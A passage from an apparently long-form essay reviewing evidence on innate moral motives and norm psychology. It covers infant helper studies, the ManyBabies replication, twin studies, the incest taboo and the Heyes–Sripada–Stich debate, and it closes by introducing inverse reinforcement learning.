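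The models also don't show which motive evolved, since fear of gossip could make people share food just as sympathy could. Cofnas regards all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs as speculation about how the beliefs could have arisen, and the same caution seems right for motives. Psychologists have therefore looked for moral motives in children too young to have learned them.

### Helpers and hinderers

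In the best-known attempt to answer this question, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007, *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*) showed babies of 6 and 10 months a puppet show in which a wooden character repeatedly failed to climb a hill. Another character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for one of these two, all twelve 6-month-olds and 14 of the sixteen 10-month-olds chose the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer.

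These results started a new field of research. In later studies, infants seemed to prefer characters who meant to help over those who helped by accident, and characters who shared things out fairly over those who did so unfairly. Researchers began to write about an "innate moral core".

Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber had bounced up and down at the top of the hill after being helped, and perhaps babies just liked the character they had seen alongside the bouncing. When the climber bounced at the bottom instead, babies preferred the character that had pushed it down. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that babies favoured the helper only if the climber looked towards the top, as it had in the original show. A climber whose eyes wandered may not have seemed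 to want to get there, in which case pushing it up would not have been helpful.

Some attempts to repeat the basic finding succeeded and others failed. Hamlin and Wynn reported in 2011 that 75% of 9-month-olds preferred a puppet that helped another puppet open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated the box show twice, each time with a different team of experimenters, and found no preference in either attempt.

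Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took unusual care to present the hill show correctly. They used animations from Hamlin's laboratory, sent her recordings of 24 pilot sessions, and began the experiment only once she was satisfied with the procedure. Of 32 infants, 16 chose the helper. In Hamlin's own laboratory, 23 out of 32 had chosen the helper after watching the same animations.

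That difference fits a wider pattern. As Schlingloff and colleagues recount, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined 26 published and unpublished studies and found an overall preference for helpers, but the effects were larger in studies by Hamlin and her associates. Her team might be better at testing babies, which is difficult, or something in its procedure might have influenced the babies without anyone noticing.

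### A thousand babies

Settling such a dispute takes one large study with a plan everyone has agreed on beforehand. ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, ran one as its fourth project. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project tested 1,018 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Hamlin was the paper's senior author.

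In the social version, 49.34% of the babies chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a control version, the climber was replaced by an object that did not try to climb, so nobody was being helped or hindered, and 55.85% of the babies chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50%, or from the other, so the babies showed no reliable preference for helpers or for upward pushing in general.

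Lucca and colleagues conclude that babies' preference for helpers is weaker or develops later than earlier studies suggested, or does not exist. If babies preferred helpers in this situation at close to the rate in the original study (26 out of 28), a study of this size would have detected it.

Defenders of the original finding have several replies. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* quotes Michael Frank, the founder of ManyBabies, who warned that "we shouldn't be so quick to jump to conclusions" about the earlier studies being wrong. Babies may engage less with animated characters on a screen than with live puppets, although 23 of the 32 infants in Hamlin's laboratory chose the helper after watching a screen. The researchers also left out 44% of the babies they tested, and those who stayed calm and reached for a toy may not be typical, but earlier studies also lost many babies.

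Alternatively, something may have changed in how laboratories test babies. *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an interview on the podcast *It's Innate*, covers Hamlin's recent trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. But if a preference shows up only in some settings, it is weak evidence for claims about human nature.

Even babies who do prefer helpers may not be judging them morally. A baby who sees one character push another up a hill might conclude that the two are friends, as *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests. She could conclude this without judging whether the helper is good.

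### Five days old

Hamlin has meanwhile tested much younger babies, about five days old. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), newborns in a hospital in Catania, Italy, saw two looping videos side by side. In one, a grey ball rolled partway up a slope and slipped back twice, and then a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Over two one-minute trials, the babies looked at the helping video for 46 seconds on average and at the hindering video for 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping one. When the first ball lay still instead of starting to climb, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the video in which it was pushed to the top. The researchers then registered their plan in advance and repeated the main part of the experiment with 18 more newborns, and again 14 looked longer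 at the helping video.

Five-day-old babies can hardly have learned what helping is. "That could be telling us something really important about human nature," Hamlin said in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*.

The newborns' preference could reflect an inborn moral motive, but the samples were tiny, and the repeat lacked the version with the motionless ball because Geraci was changing universities and lost access to newborns. The second ball also continues the first ball's movement in the helping video but reverses it in the hindering video, so newborns might prefer to watch things that move in harmony. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that the babies may have responded to something social rather than moral.

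Looking longer at a character also doesn't show that a baby likes it, since people stare at car crashes. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that older babies looked more at helpers too, but did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. Babies may notice the difference between helping and hindering very early and take much longer to care about it. For now, the newborn result needs to be repeated on the scale of the ManyBabies study, and the claim that babies under a year old prefer helpers is poorly supported.

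### Toddlers who help

Toddlers help people who are struggling with a task. In a 2006 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full. Of 24 children aged 18 months, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds, although nobody asked them to or thanked them. When the adult threw the peg down on purpose, they mostly left it there, so they had evidently worked out what he wanted.

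A child might help because she likes joining in or likes the attention. To find out, Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen when a person is aroused. The children's pupils stayed wide while an adult who needed help got none. Their pupils shrank when they helped him, and just as much when someone else did. A child who wanted the credit should not have been satisfied by someone else helping, so this is quite good evidence that the children wanted the adult to get what he needed.

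This kindness has clear limits. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review of research on rodents and young children, describes a study in which two-and-a-half-year-olds could pull one lever that rewarded only themselves or another that also rewarded a second child. Most chose to reward both, whether or not the other child had done so earlier, but they gave up nothing by doing so. In a 2010 study by Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell, toddlers helped less readily and needed more hints when helping demanded more of them, such as giving their own blanket to an adult who was cold.

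Helping also depends on how adults treat the child. Audun Dahl and colleagues encouraged and praised some babies during simple helping tasks. Among those younger than 15 months, the encouraged babies helped twice as often as the others, and they kept helping more for several turns after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement made no difference to older babies, perhaps because they had already received plenty at home. In a 2014 study by Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck, one- and two-year-olds helped a stranger much more after a few minutes of rolling a ball back and forth with her than after playing next to her with a separate ball.

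These experiments suggest that adults can strengthen toddlers' helping, but not that they create the wish behind it. Adults can teach a baby through praise that picking things up is good, but it is harder to see how praise could make her pupils shrink when somebody else picks them up. Still, an 18-month-old has spent a year and a half with caregivers, and no experiment on toddlers can exclude the effects of that experience.

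### What twins can and can't show

In twin studies, researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Knafo and Plomin did this for kindness in British twins. Suppose that ratings of kindness correlate 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. Sharing the other half of these genes raises the correlation by 0.2, so all of them account for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of the variation. This share is the trait's *heritability*. Subtracting it from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the 20% that comes from growing up in the same home. The remaining 40% comes from each twin's own experiences and from errors in the ratings.

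The calculation assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their kindness. Parents' ratings can also reflect how they see the twins. David Cesarini and colleagues avoided relying on parents' ratings in 2009 by having adult Swedish twins make decisions about real money. Genes accounted for only about 20% of the differences in how much the twins gave away, but a single decision is an imprecise measure of generosity, which would lower the figure.

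A trait can be innate without being heritable, because heritability measures how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences. Nearly everybody is born with ten fingers, and most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of having ten fingers is close to zero. Sympathy could also be innate and have no heritability, if everyone had the same amount. Kindness, meanwhile, could seem heritable even if no gene affects it directly, because a child's genes may make her placid or fond of company, and this may make her seem kind. Twin studies show that some people find it easier than others to be good, for reasons they did not choose, but not which motives people in general are born with.

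### Children who don't feel for others

Children who lack a motive are in some ways more informative. A small number show little guilt or empathy and don't much mind what others think of them, which psychologists call having *callous-unemotional traits*. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied these traits in thousands of seven-year-old British twins. Among children with serious behaviour problems and these traits, genes accounted for about 81% of the difference between their conduct and other children's. Among those with serious behaviour problems but without these traits, the figure was 30%.

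The trouble seems to involve how children react to other people's fear. Abigail Marsh and colleagues reported in 2008 that the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to threats and emotional expressions, reacted less to frightened faces in young people with callous-unemotional traits. Tobias Grossmann and colleagues studied altruism, the other end of the range, in *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* (2018). Babies whose first look at a frightened face lasted longer were more likely to help an adult at 14 months, although their total looking time did not clearly predict helping.

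Callous children usually know the rules. Researchers have long argued about whether adults with psychopathy, a disorder marked by similar traits, understand right and wrong. Prinz relies on a 1995 study by James Blair in which psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and concludes that they can't make proper moral judgments because they lack the emotions these require. But in a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl told prisoners how many of the acts on a list people considered wrong even without a rule against them. Prisoners with more psychopathic traits identified those acts about as well as other prisoners did. If they can do that, their problem is more that wrongdoing doesn't bother them than that they can't recognize it.

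Even here, upbringing matters. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adopted children. Those whose biological mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, even though these mothers had not raised them. But the link disappeared when the adoptive mothers gave a lot of praise and affection. The missing motive is therefore better described as a weak one that a warm family can strengthen. This fits Kochanska's finding that fearless children behave better when they have a secure relationship with their mother.

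Prinz has a more basic doubt about sympathy. He thinks another person's scream distresses people for the same reason a snake does, because it means danger is near. That may well explain the newborn who cries when another newborn cries, but not the toddler who walks over and offers her own toy rabbit, since the sensible response to danger is to leave. Prinz is closer to his opponents than he sounds on one point, since he accepts that people are naturally sociable and become fond of one another, and that this leads them to make rules against harm.

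### Brothers, sisters and the incest taboo

Aversion to incest is the best case for an inborn motive that matches a specific norm. Nearly every known society forbids marriage between brother and sister. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people who live together as small children come to find each other sexually unattractive. Such children are usually siblings, and children whose parents are siblings are more likely to inherit genetic diseases, so ordinary natural selection could spread this aversion with little or no help from kin selection.

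There is good evidence that people raised together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to each other. In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults. On Israeli kibbutzim, children of about the same age grew up together in communal houses. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 2,800 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found none between two people who had shared a group throughout their first six years.

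Cofnas raises two objections, taken from Wolf and the philosopher Bernard Williams, to many writers' conclusion that the taboo simply expresses the aversion. First, people feel the aversion toward those they grew up with, but the taboo covers siblings, including those who have only just met. Second, the taboo applies to everyone, and a person can be averse to doing something himself, such as eating oysters, without wanting to ban others from doing it.

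Defenders of Westermarck can answer that people who feel this disgust themselves also come to condemn the same behavior in others. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel reported in 2012 that people who had grown up in the same kibbutz group were averse to sex with each other and also disapproved of it between other members of such groups. Cofnas thinks that people have misread this study. Even if they have read it correctly, the Taiwanese marriages are hard to explain if the aversion produces the norm, because custom required those couples to marry despite their aversion.

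The aversion probably helps the taboo last, because a rule that few people want to break is easy to keep. People may also have noticed harm to the children of siblings and concluded that such unions were wrong. Either way, the inborn part is a feeling about particular people, and communities made the rule.

### The same virtues in sixty societies

If inborn motives did fix the content of norms, people everywhere should agree on at least some of them. Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for such agreement in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they derived seven kinds of conduct that people ought to approve of everywhere:

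- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed things fairly
- respecting what others already possess

They then searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for passages in which people judged such conduct. In 961 of 962 cases, people considered it good. The exception came from the islands of Chuuk, in Micronesia, where respect for property apparently conflicted with admiration for bravery. An anthropologist had written that people there admired a man who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of anyone.

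Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey to 256 societies in 2024, using a computer to count words associated with each of the seven. They found most of the seven in most societies and in every region. Counting words is cruder than reading, because a passage that mentions courage may be mocking it. But the counts agreed reasonably well with what human readers had found in the first 60 societies.

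Such wide agreement is evidence against the idea that a culture can make a virtue of anything, but it is weaker evidence about what people are born with. Prinz points out that most cultures have fire, weapons, clothing and marriage, and many have taxes and schools, yet nobody thinks taxes are innate. People everywhere face similar problems and have similar brains, so they often arrive at similar solutions. A village whose members did not return favours or respect each other's property would not stay together for long, so its customs would not survive for anthropologists to record.

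Prinz also gives an example of a universal trait that is biological but not specialised for its present use. People can hear a sharp boundary between similar speech sounds, such as "b" and "p". Chinchillas can too, which suggests that the ability is not an adaptation for language. Similarly, a general fondness for company could help produce Curry's seven virtues without being an instinct for any of them.

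The survey also recorded only whether people approved of each kind of conduct. It did not cover the questions that most moral disagreement is about, such as who counts as a relative, what a person can own, and whether someone should help a brother if that means cheating the village.

### What the motives leave open

The best-supported inborn motives are attachment to the people one grows up with and cares for, concern for someone in visible distress or difficulty, and sexual aversion to childhood companions. There are good evolutionary reasons to expect each of them. Several kinds of evidence also support inborn concern for others, including studies of toddlers' pupils and of children who show little such concern. A preference for helpers over hinderers is not on this list because the best evidence for it has not held up.

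It is less clear whether people are born with a concern for fairness. In 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues let children in seven countries accept or reject unequal splits of sweets between themselves and another child. If they rejected a split, neither child got any. In all seven countries, children came to reject splits that gave them less than the other child, but in only three did older children also reject splits that gave them more. Resentment at getting less may well develop everywhere. But only minding when someone else gets less amounts to a concern for fairness, and that seems to depend much more on where a child grows up.

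Even the well-supported motives do very little to determine which norms people adopt. A wish to help one's family can support a custom that a successful man must find jobs for his cousins, but other places have laws against such favoritism because people have that same wish. Sympathy can make a bystander want a thief punished if she focuses on the victim, or let off if she focuses on the thief. Cofnas accepts that some very general norms, such as a ban on indiscriminate violence within the group, may have become partly genetic after people enforced them for long enough. Beyond that, he thinks biology affects the content of morality mainly by shaping what people want, and people then make and enforce rules that suit them. Since people want different things, the rules also depend on who has the power to impose them.

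The woman at the tram stop may feel sorry for the man who lost his wallet and also have hungry children at home. She was probably born disposed to care about both him and her children, but not with a rule for deciding who should get the cash.

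## Do people inherit a special mental system for norms, or does each generation build it?

If people are born caring about others but without rules, every child has to learn which rules apply where she lives and come to feel bound by them. Nearly all children manage this, wherever their ancestors came from. Some researchers think this is because people inherit a mental system specialised for norms. Others think people inherit only general abilities, and that adults build the specialised system in each generation by talking to children and reacting to what they do.

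### Learning a norm and being moved by it

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich 2012, first published in 2006) proposes that people have two innate mechanisms for norms. The *acquisition mechanism* detects behaviour that suggests a norm, infers what the norm is, and passes it to the *execution mechanism*. The execution mechanism stores the norm, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish violators.

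Suppose a girl moves to a village where people take off their shoes before entering a house. She sees a neighbour frown at her brother's boots and works out the rule. From then on she feels she ought to take her shoes off, even in an empty house, and she gets cross with a cousin who doesn't. If Sripada and Stich are right, she learned the rule without deciding to, because the mechanism that acquires norms works automatically and nobody can switch it off, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence.

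In this model, teaching, sanctions and inborn motives depend on one another. The girl learns a norm from the neighbour's frown, which is a sanction. An inborn mechanism motivates her to follow the norm, and her cousin then learns it from her crossness.

Sripada and Stich leave open which cues children use to learn norms and how the mind stores them. They doubt that children need to see punishment to learn a norm, because children learn some norms they have never seen anyone break. Spoken instruction is one likely cue. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards found that young children heard repeated instructions, commands and threats both in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and in a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York. As for storage, the mind might hold general rules, or it might hold vivid examples, such as stealing from the church collection plate, and condemn whatever resembles them.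 If it stores examples, a person could judge the same act differently on different days, depending on which examples she had recently thought about.

### Four kinds of evidence

Sripada and Stich argue for an innate mental system for norms on the grounds that norms exist in every society and matter a great deal, that children acquire them early, and that people follow and enforce them as ends in themselves. Heyes accepts most of these claims but denies that they are evidence of an innate system.

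Norms in different societies tend to cover the same subjects but differ in the details. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of Malaysia, who forbid even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who often settle conflicts by fighting and admire displays of bravado. Even the ban on marriage between brother and sister has exceptions, since such couples married openly in Roman Egypt. An inherited mechanism for learning whatever the local norms are would produce this mixture. Heyes replies that similar people with similar problems would produce it without one, and Prinz makes much the same argument about widely shared virtues. That seems right for norms about violence or sharing food, but it works less well for strict rules about clothes and greetings, because it is hard to see what problem many of those rules solve.

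The importance of norms is weaker evidence for an inherited system. Norms govern food, sex and status, which affect how many children people have, so natural selection could have favoured people who were good at handling norms. Heyes points out that reading is also important, but writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for reading. Selection could also have improved norm learning just by making people pay more attention to faces or care more about approval.

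The psychologist Denise Cummins found that three- and four-year-olds reason much better about whether someone is breaking a rule than about whether a similar statement is true. Sripada and Stich add that children get angry with people who break rules, although hardly anyone teaches them to. For example, a child who learns that hitting babies is wrong doesn't also have to be taught to get angry with people who hit babies.

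Heyes objects that early development is evidence of innateness only if the child had no chance to learn, and that Sripada and Stich did not check this. Children see their parents get angry with wrongdoers, even if their parents never tell them to do the same. This is a good reply to the claim about anger, but Cummins's result is harder to explain by imitation, although three-year-olds have had far more practice with rules than with checking whether statements are true.

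Sripada and Stich cite people who return a wallet full of cash, or tip at a roadside restaurant they will never visit again, as evidence that people follow norms for their own sake. They also describe a study in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues showed people films of someone doing wrong and offered them a choice of endings. People preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, was humiliated in public and knew why. They rejected an ending in which he felt real remorse and became a better person, even though that would also have stopped him from doing it again.

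Heyes agrees that people follow norms and punish violations as ends in themselves, but she thinks they can learn to do so. Her example is a child in Victorian England who has to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because adults smile at her when she does. Once the feeling of standing up has gone together with smiles often enough, it becomes pleasant in itself, and she stands up even if nobody smiles. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*, and it happens in many animals.

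It may well happen in children too. But pleasures learned in this way usually fade when the rewards stop, and people keep following some norms for decades after moving away from anyone who rewarded them for it. Heyes could answer that occasional approval is enough to keep a habit going, as occasional winnings keep a gambler playing. That explanation would work less well for a person who follows a norm that everyone around her now despises.

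Heyes's account of punishment relies on evidence that bystanders seldom make sacrifices to punish strangers outside the laboratory, but *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) describes considerable disagreement about this. She also notes that rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight, so an appetite for aggression in humans needs no special explanation. However, this doesn't explain why people direct their aggression at rule-breakers.

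Heyes also cites evidence against the model itself, including signs that people confuse what is common with what is right. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that most of a group listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and said things like "that's not allowed". Adults made a similar mistake in an experiment about an invented hunting tool. Their idea of a normal tool mixed up how long the tools usually were with how long a good one should be. Heyes argues that a mechanism dedicated to what people ought to do should not keep confusing it with what they usually do.

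A nativist can reply that common behaviour is often required, so a mechanism that treats frequency as a clue would usually be right. Heyes calls this a fudge unless someone specifies when mistaking common behaviour for required behaviour would have been useful to our ancestors. That is too harsh, because a rule of thumb that takes little effort can be worth having even if its mistakes are never useful. Still, if the supposed norm mechanism handles frequencies just as the rest of the mind does, there is less reason to think it is separate.

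### How caring about norms could have spread

Most researchers who believe in an innate norm system think it evolved by *gene-culture coevolution*, in which customs affect which genes spread. In the standard example, genes that let adults digest milk became common among some peoples after they began to keep dairy animals. Punishment for breaking norms could similarly have favoured people who learned the norms quickly and disliked breaking them. The norms themselves could keep changing by custom while the ability to learn and follow them became innate.

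Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017). They simulated groups whose members chose whether to join in a collective task, such as hunting or fighting a neighbouring group, and whether to punish those who didn't. Each member weighed the material results of a choice against the value of following the norm.

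In simplified form, suppose joining a hunt leaves a man *c* units worse off than staying at home, and others will fine him *f* units if he stays. Following the norm has a value of *v*, and *w* is the weight he gives to norms, from 0 if he cares only about material results to 1 if he cares only about norms. He joins the hunt when

*w* × *v* > (1 − *w*) × (*c* − *f*).

If *c* = 6 and *v* = 10, a man with a weight of 0.2 stays at home when there is no fine, because 0.2 × 10 = 2 is less than 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. He would join only if his weight were above 0.375. If the others fine him 4 units for staying, he joins, because 2 is more than 0.8 × (6 − 4) = 1.6, although he cares no more about the norm than before.

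The weight *w* evolves. Feeling virtuous does not in itself lead people to have more children, so a greater weight can spread only if it leads to material success. A man who joins the hunt while others stay at home loses out to them, but a group with many such men brings home more meat and does better than other groups. In the simulations, people began with no concern for norms, and internalisation spread under a wide range of conditions.

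Internalisation spread much more easily when the group's norms required people to punish free-riders as well as take part. Norms that required only taking part had little effect. Free-riders can benefit from the work of people who only do their share, but punishment makes free-riding unprofitable, so even people who care little about the norm take part. The model also suggests that people punish at a loss to themselves, even when nobody punishes those who don't, because they have internalised a norm that requires it. By the end of the simulations, most people gave norms a moderate weight, but sometimes a few would make any sacrifice for the group and a few ignored norms altogether.

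These simulations show that a capacity for internalisation could have evolved, but not that it did. They also take the norms as given. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (2024), which builds on the model, likewise keeps the norm constant through all generations. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gavrilets and Richerson assume that people could already learn norms by reinforcement. Their model doesn't specify the psychological mechanism behind the weight *w*. A gene that made people hungrier for approval might raise *w* just as well as a gene for a specialised norm system. The model is therefore consistent with Sripada and Stich's account but doesn't favour it over Heyes's.

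### Useful norms and costly ones

A person who can internalise norms may internalise bad ones. The economist Herbert Gintis modelled this problem in 2003, drawing on an idea of Herbert Simon's. Gintis showed that genes for internalising norms can spread if the norms people internalise mostly benefit them, and that norms that disadvantage the individual can then "hitchhike", spreading alongside the beneficial ones.

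Children often benefit from accepting what their elders say. Heyes describes how children in West Africa learn to scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. A child who tried to discover a safe method by herself would almost certainly die first, so it is much safer for her to copy the adults without asking for proof. But she may then also accept, on the same authority, that she must give much of her manioc to the neighbours.

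Suppose a child internalises ten norms. Nine each bring her 2 units of benefit, and the tenth takes away 5. She gains 18 − 5 = 13 units overall, much more than if she had internalised none. She would gain even more by accepting only the nine useful norms, but she would have to know which they were. If people could easily tell, the norms that leave them worse off could not spread alongside the useful ones.

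The calculation works even if the tenth norm helps nobody. Gintis argued that competition between groups tends to remove norms that harm the whole group, so the surviving norms that disadvantage their followers mostly benefit other people. That may be true in the long run, but a harmful norm can last a very long time, as foot-binding did in China for most of a thousand years.

### Children in eight societies

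In 2020 Bailey House and colleagues published a study of how children's sharing develops in eight societies, ranging from modern cities to small communities of foragers and farmers. They tested whether people would give up part of a reward so that someone else could have some, and asked adults which choice was right. Before choosing, some children heard that sharing was right, and others that keeping everything was right.

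Adults in the eight societies differed in how much they shared, and what people in a society judged to be right predicted how much its adults shared. Children's responses to being told the norm developed in much the same way everywhere. In middle childhood, from about age six to eleven, children began to respond more to the norm, and their sharing came to differ between societies. House and colleagues concluded that children everywhere develop the same psychology for responding to norms, and that this psychology leads them to behave differently where norms differ.

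The results fit Sripada and Stich's model well, since they would expect a common mechanism to produce different behaviour in different places. But Heyes could accept them too, because by age six, children in every society have spent years hearing adults tell them what they should do. The study would favour a specialised system more clearly if children had become more responsive to norms without becoming more responsive to other kinds of adult advice, such as which path is quicker.

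The late age is also a small problem for the model. In a 2013 study by Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris, children as young as three said they ought to share stickers equally but kept most of them, and only the oldest, at seven and eight, did roughly what they said they should. If storing a norm automatically creates a motive to follow it, that motive must at first be weaker than the desire to keep the stickers.

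### Heyes's alternative

Heyes calls her rival account the *cognitive gadget* theory. A cognitive gadget is a specialised way of thinking that children build by interacting with other people, and reading is the clearest example. Nobody inherits a mechanism for reading, but practised readers have one, and it works so automatically that they can't look at a word without reading it.

In Heyes's theory, young children follow and enforce norms without thinking about norms at all. They repeat what has brought them smiles and hugs, as they repeat what has brought them toys. They also like what is familiar and dislike what surprises them, so they are friendlier to people who behave in the usual way. These processes are inherited, but they serve many purposes and many animals have them. (They might also explain why people have strict rules about such things as greetings, where nothing much seems to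 be at stake.)

Children start to think explicitly about norms later, as they begin to understand what other people expect of them. They hear parents, teachers and other children talk about what is fair or allowed, and learn to reason in those terms. They also learn to interpret their feelings. A girl who doesn't help her brother may feel uneasy, and once she understands that people expected her to help, she can recognise the feeling as guilt.

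Heyes has some evidence that this kind of thinking depends on upbringing. In one comparison, children in China were more helpful from the age of three to people who had helped others, whereas German children did this only from the age of five. In another study, which followed children aged 10 to 15, moral reasoning advanced more when parents and friends asked for the children's opinions and checked that they had understood what the children meant. Scores on tests of moral reasoning also rise with years of education. But these tests measure how well people talk about moral problems, a skill that conversation and schooling would improve, so they are weaker evidence about whether people feel bound by a norm.

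### Separating genes, learning and culture

Heyes wants researchers to test such claims with an extended version of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They should first ask whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to build the ability. If they don't, some of the information must come from genes. If they do, researchers can compare ages, individuals, societies and species to see what the ability varies with. If it varies with what children can discover by their own efforts, it comes from individual learning, and if it varies with what other people know and pass on, it comes from culture.

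Heyes applies similar reasoning to newborns who cry when they hear crying, which many people see as a sign of inborn empathy. In a 1971 study, newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at those of a six-month-old. This is odd if they are responding to someone else's distress. Heyes suggests that babies learn the response by hearing themselves cry when they are upset, so their surroundings contain enough information to learn it from. However, Marco Dondi and colleagues reported in 1999 that newborns showed more distress at another baby's cry than at their own, so the example is weaker evidence than she suggests.

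The scheme is sensible, but "enough information" is as hard to measure here as in the argument about moral grammar.

Some critics object that a gadget for norms would have become mostly inherited over time. If thinking about norms helped people survive for thousands of generations, any gene that made it easier to learn should have spread, until children needed hardly any help from adults. Heyes replies that such genes bring little advantage if children can already learn the skill easily and reliably from other people. She also cites research showing that snakes catch people's attention more than flowers do, but that once people have learned to fear either one, the fear fades equally fast. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice without building a separate way of learning about snakes. If it did the same for norms, for example by making children unusually alert to disapproval, then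 much of the dispute is about how much has to be inherited before it counts as a system.

### Replies to Heyes

Heyes's article appeared with 14 commentaries, and few of the commentators defended Sripada and Stich's model as it stood. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), who study how young children enforce norms, agree with many of her criticisms but think her account assumes too little. They prefer a middle position in which people inherit a capacity to form goals and intentions together, and norms develop from it. This capacity would be unique to humans but not specialised for norms.

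Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, objects that supporters of this view look for results that fit it and seldom test it against a rival theory. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the gadget theory, since most of the evidence for that theory comes from studies designed for other purposes.

Other commentators questioned whether there is a gadget at all. Sterelny suggested that people may think about norms the same way they think about anything else, so that only the subject is special. Heyes admits that he may be right. She calls her view that norm thinking uses special methods a hunch, and it rests partly on research into how people reason about permissions and obligations, most of it with Western participants. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks instead that people inherit their norm psychology, and that it began as a practical skill, which evolved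 because it helped people pass on difficult crafts such as making stone tools.

Some researchers go further than Heyes. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, argue that people learn to think in terms of groups too. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that a single system is responsible for norms and think many different processes can maintain a norm. If so, researchers would have to ask separately whether each process is innate.

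On present evidence, Heyes has the stronger argument about what the four facts prove, because general learning could explain most of them. She has done less to show that it actually does. Her account is weakest at explaining the feeling of being bound by a norm, which she concedes in her reply that she neglected.

### Experiments that would help to decide

Heyes proposes two tests based on the experiments in which young children protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult. She suspects that they protest because the puppet's action is unfamiliar or because they have learned to expect approval for copying adults. If the cause is unfamiliarity, they should protest less once they have seen the puppet's action as often as the adult's. If the cause is expected approval, and an experimenter first rewards them for doing the opposite of what adults do, they should start to protest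 when the puppet copies the adult. Children who think there is a right way to handle the object should change much less in either case.

Defenders of a richer account already have a partial answer to the first test. In the 2008 games, the puppet made the same movement whether or not it was a mistake, and children objected more when it was. So the strangeness of the movement alone can't explain their protests. No similar control rules out the expectation of approval as an explanation, so the second test is more useful.

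Deaf children born to hearing parents could provide evidence about the role of conversation. Many of them learn sign language late, have little conversation in their early years, and are late to understand that other people can have false beliefs. If Heyes is right, they should also be late to reason about what is allowed or required, even if they copy and comply as readily as other children. If they reason about norms as early as hearing children do, it will be hard to maintain that adults build this ability in children by talking with them.

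## Can values be inferred from behaviour alone?

A newcomer to a village can see that people take off their shoes at the door, but she has to work out why. A machine that learns by watching people has the same problem, which computer scientists have studied since about 2000 under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. The program starts from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing something and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and learns how to behave.

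Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, intended their method to help machines learn skills from experts and to help scientists find out what an animal or a person is trying to achieve. Economists were already doing something very similar (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In 1987 John Rust used records of when a bus-maintenance manager in Madison, Wisconsin, had replaced engines to work out how he weighed the price of a new engine against the trouble of running an old one.

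Copying what people do is little help when circumstances change, though it may seem simpler than inferring what they want. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that past sales are a poor guide to what Danes would buy under a lower tax. Economists who have inferred what Danish drivers want in a car can at least make a reasoned prediction.

### Working backwards from a choice

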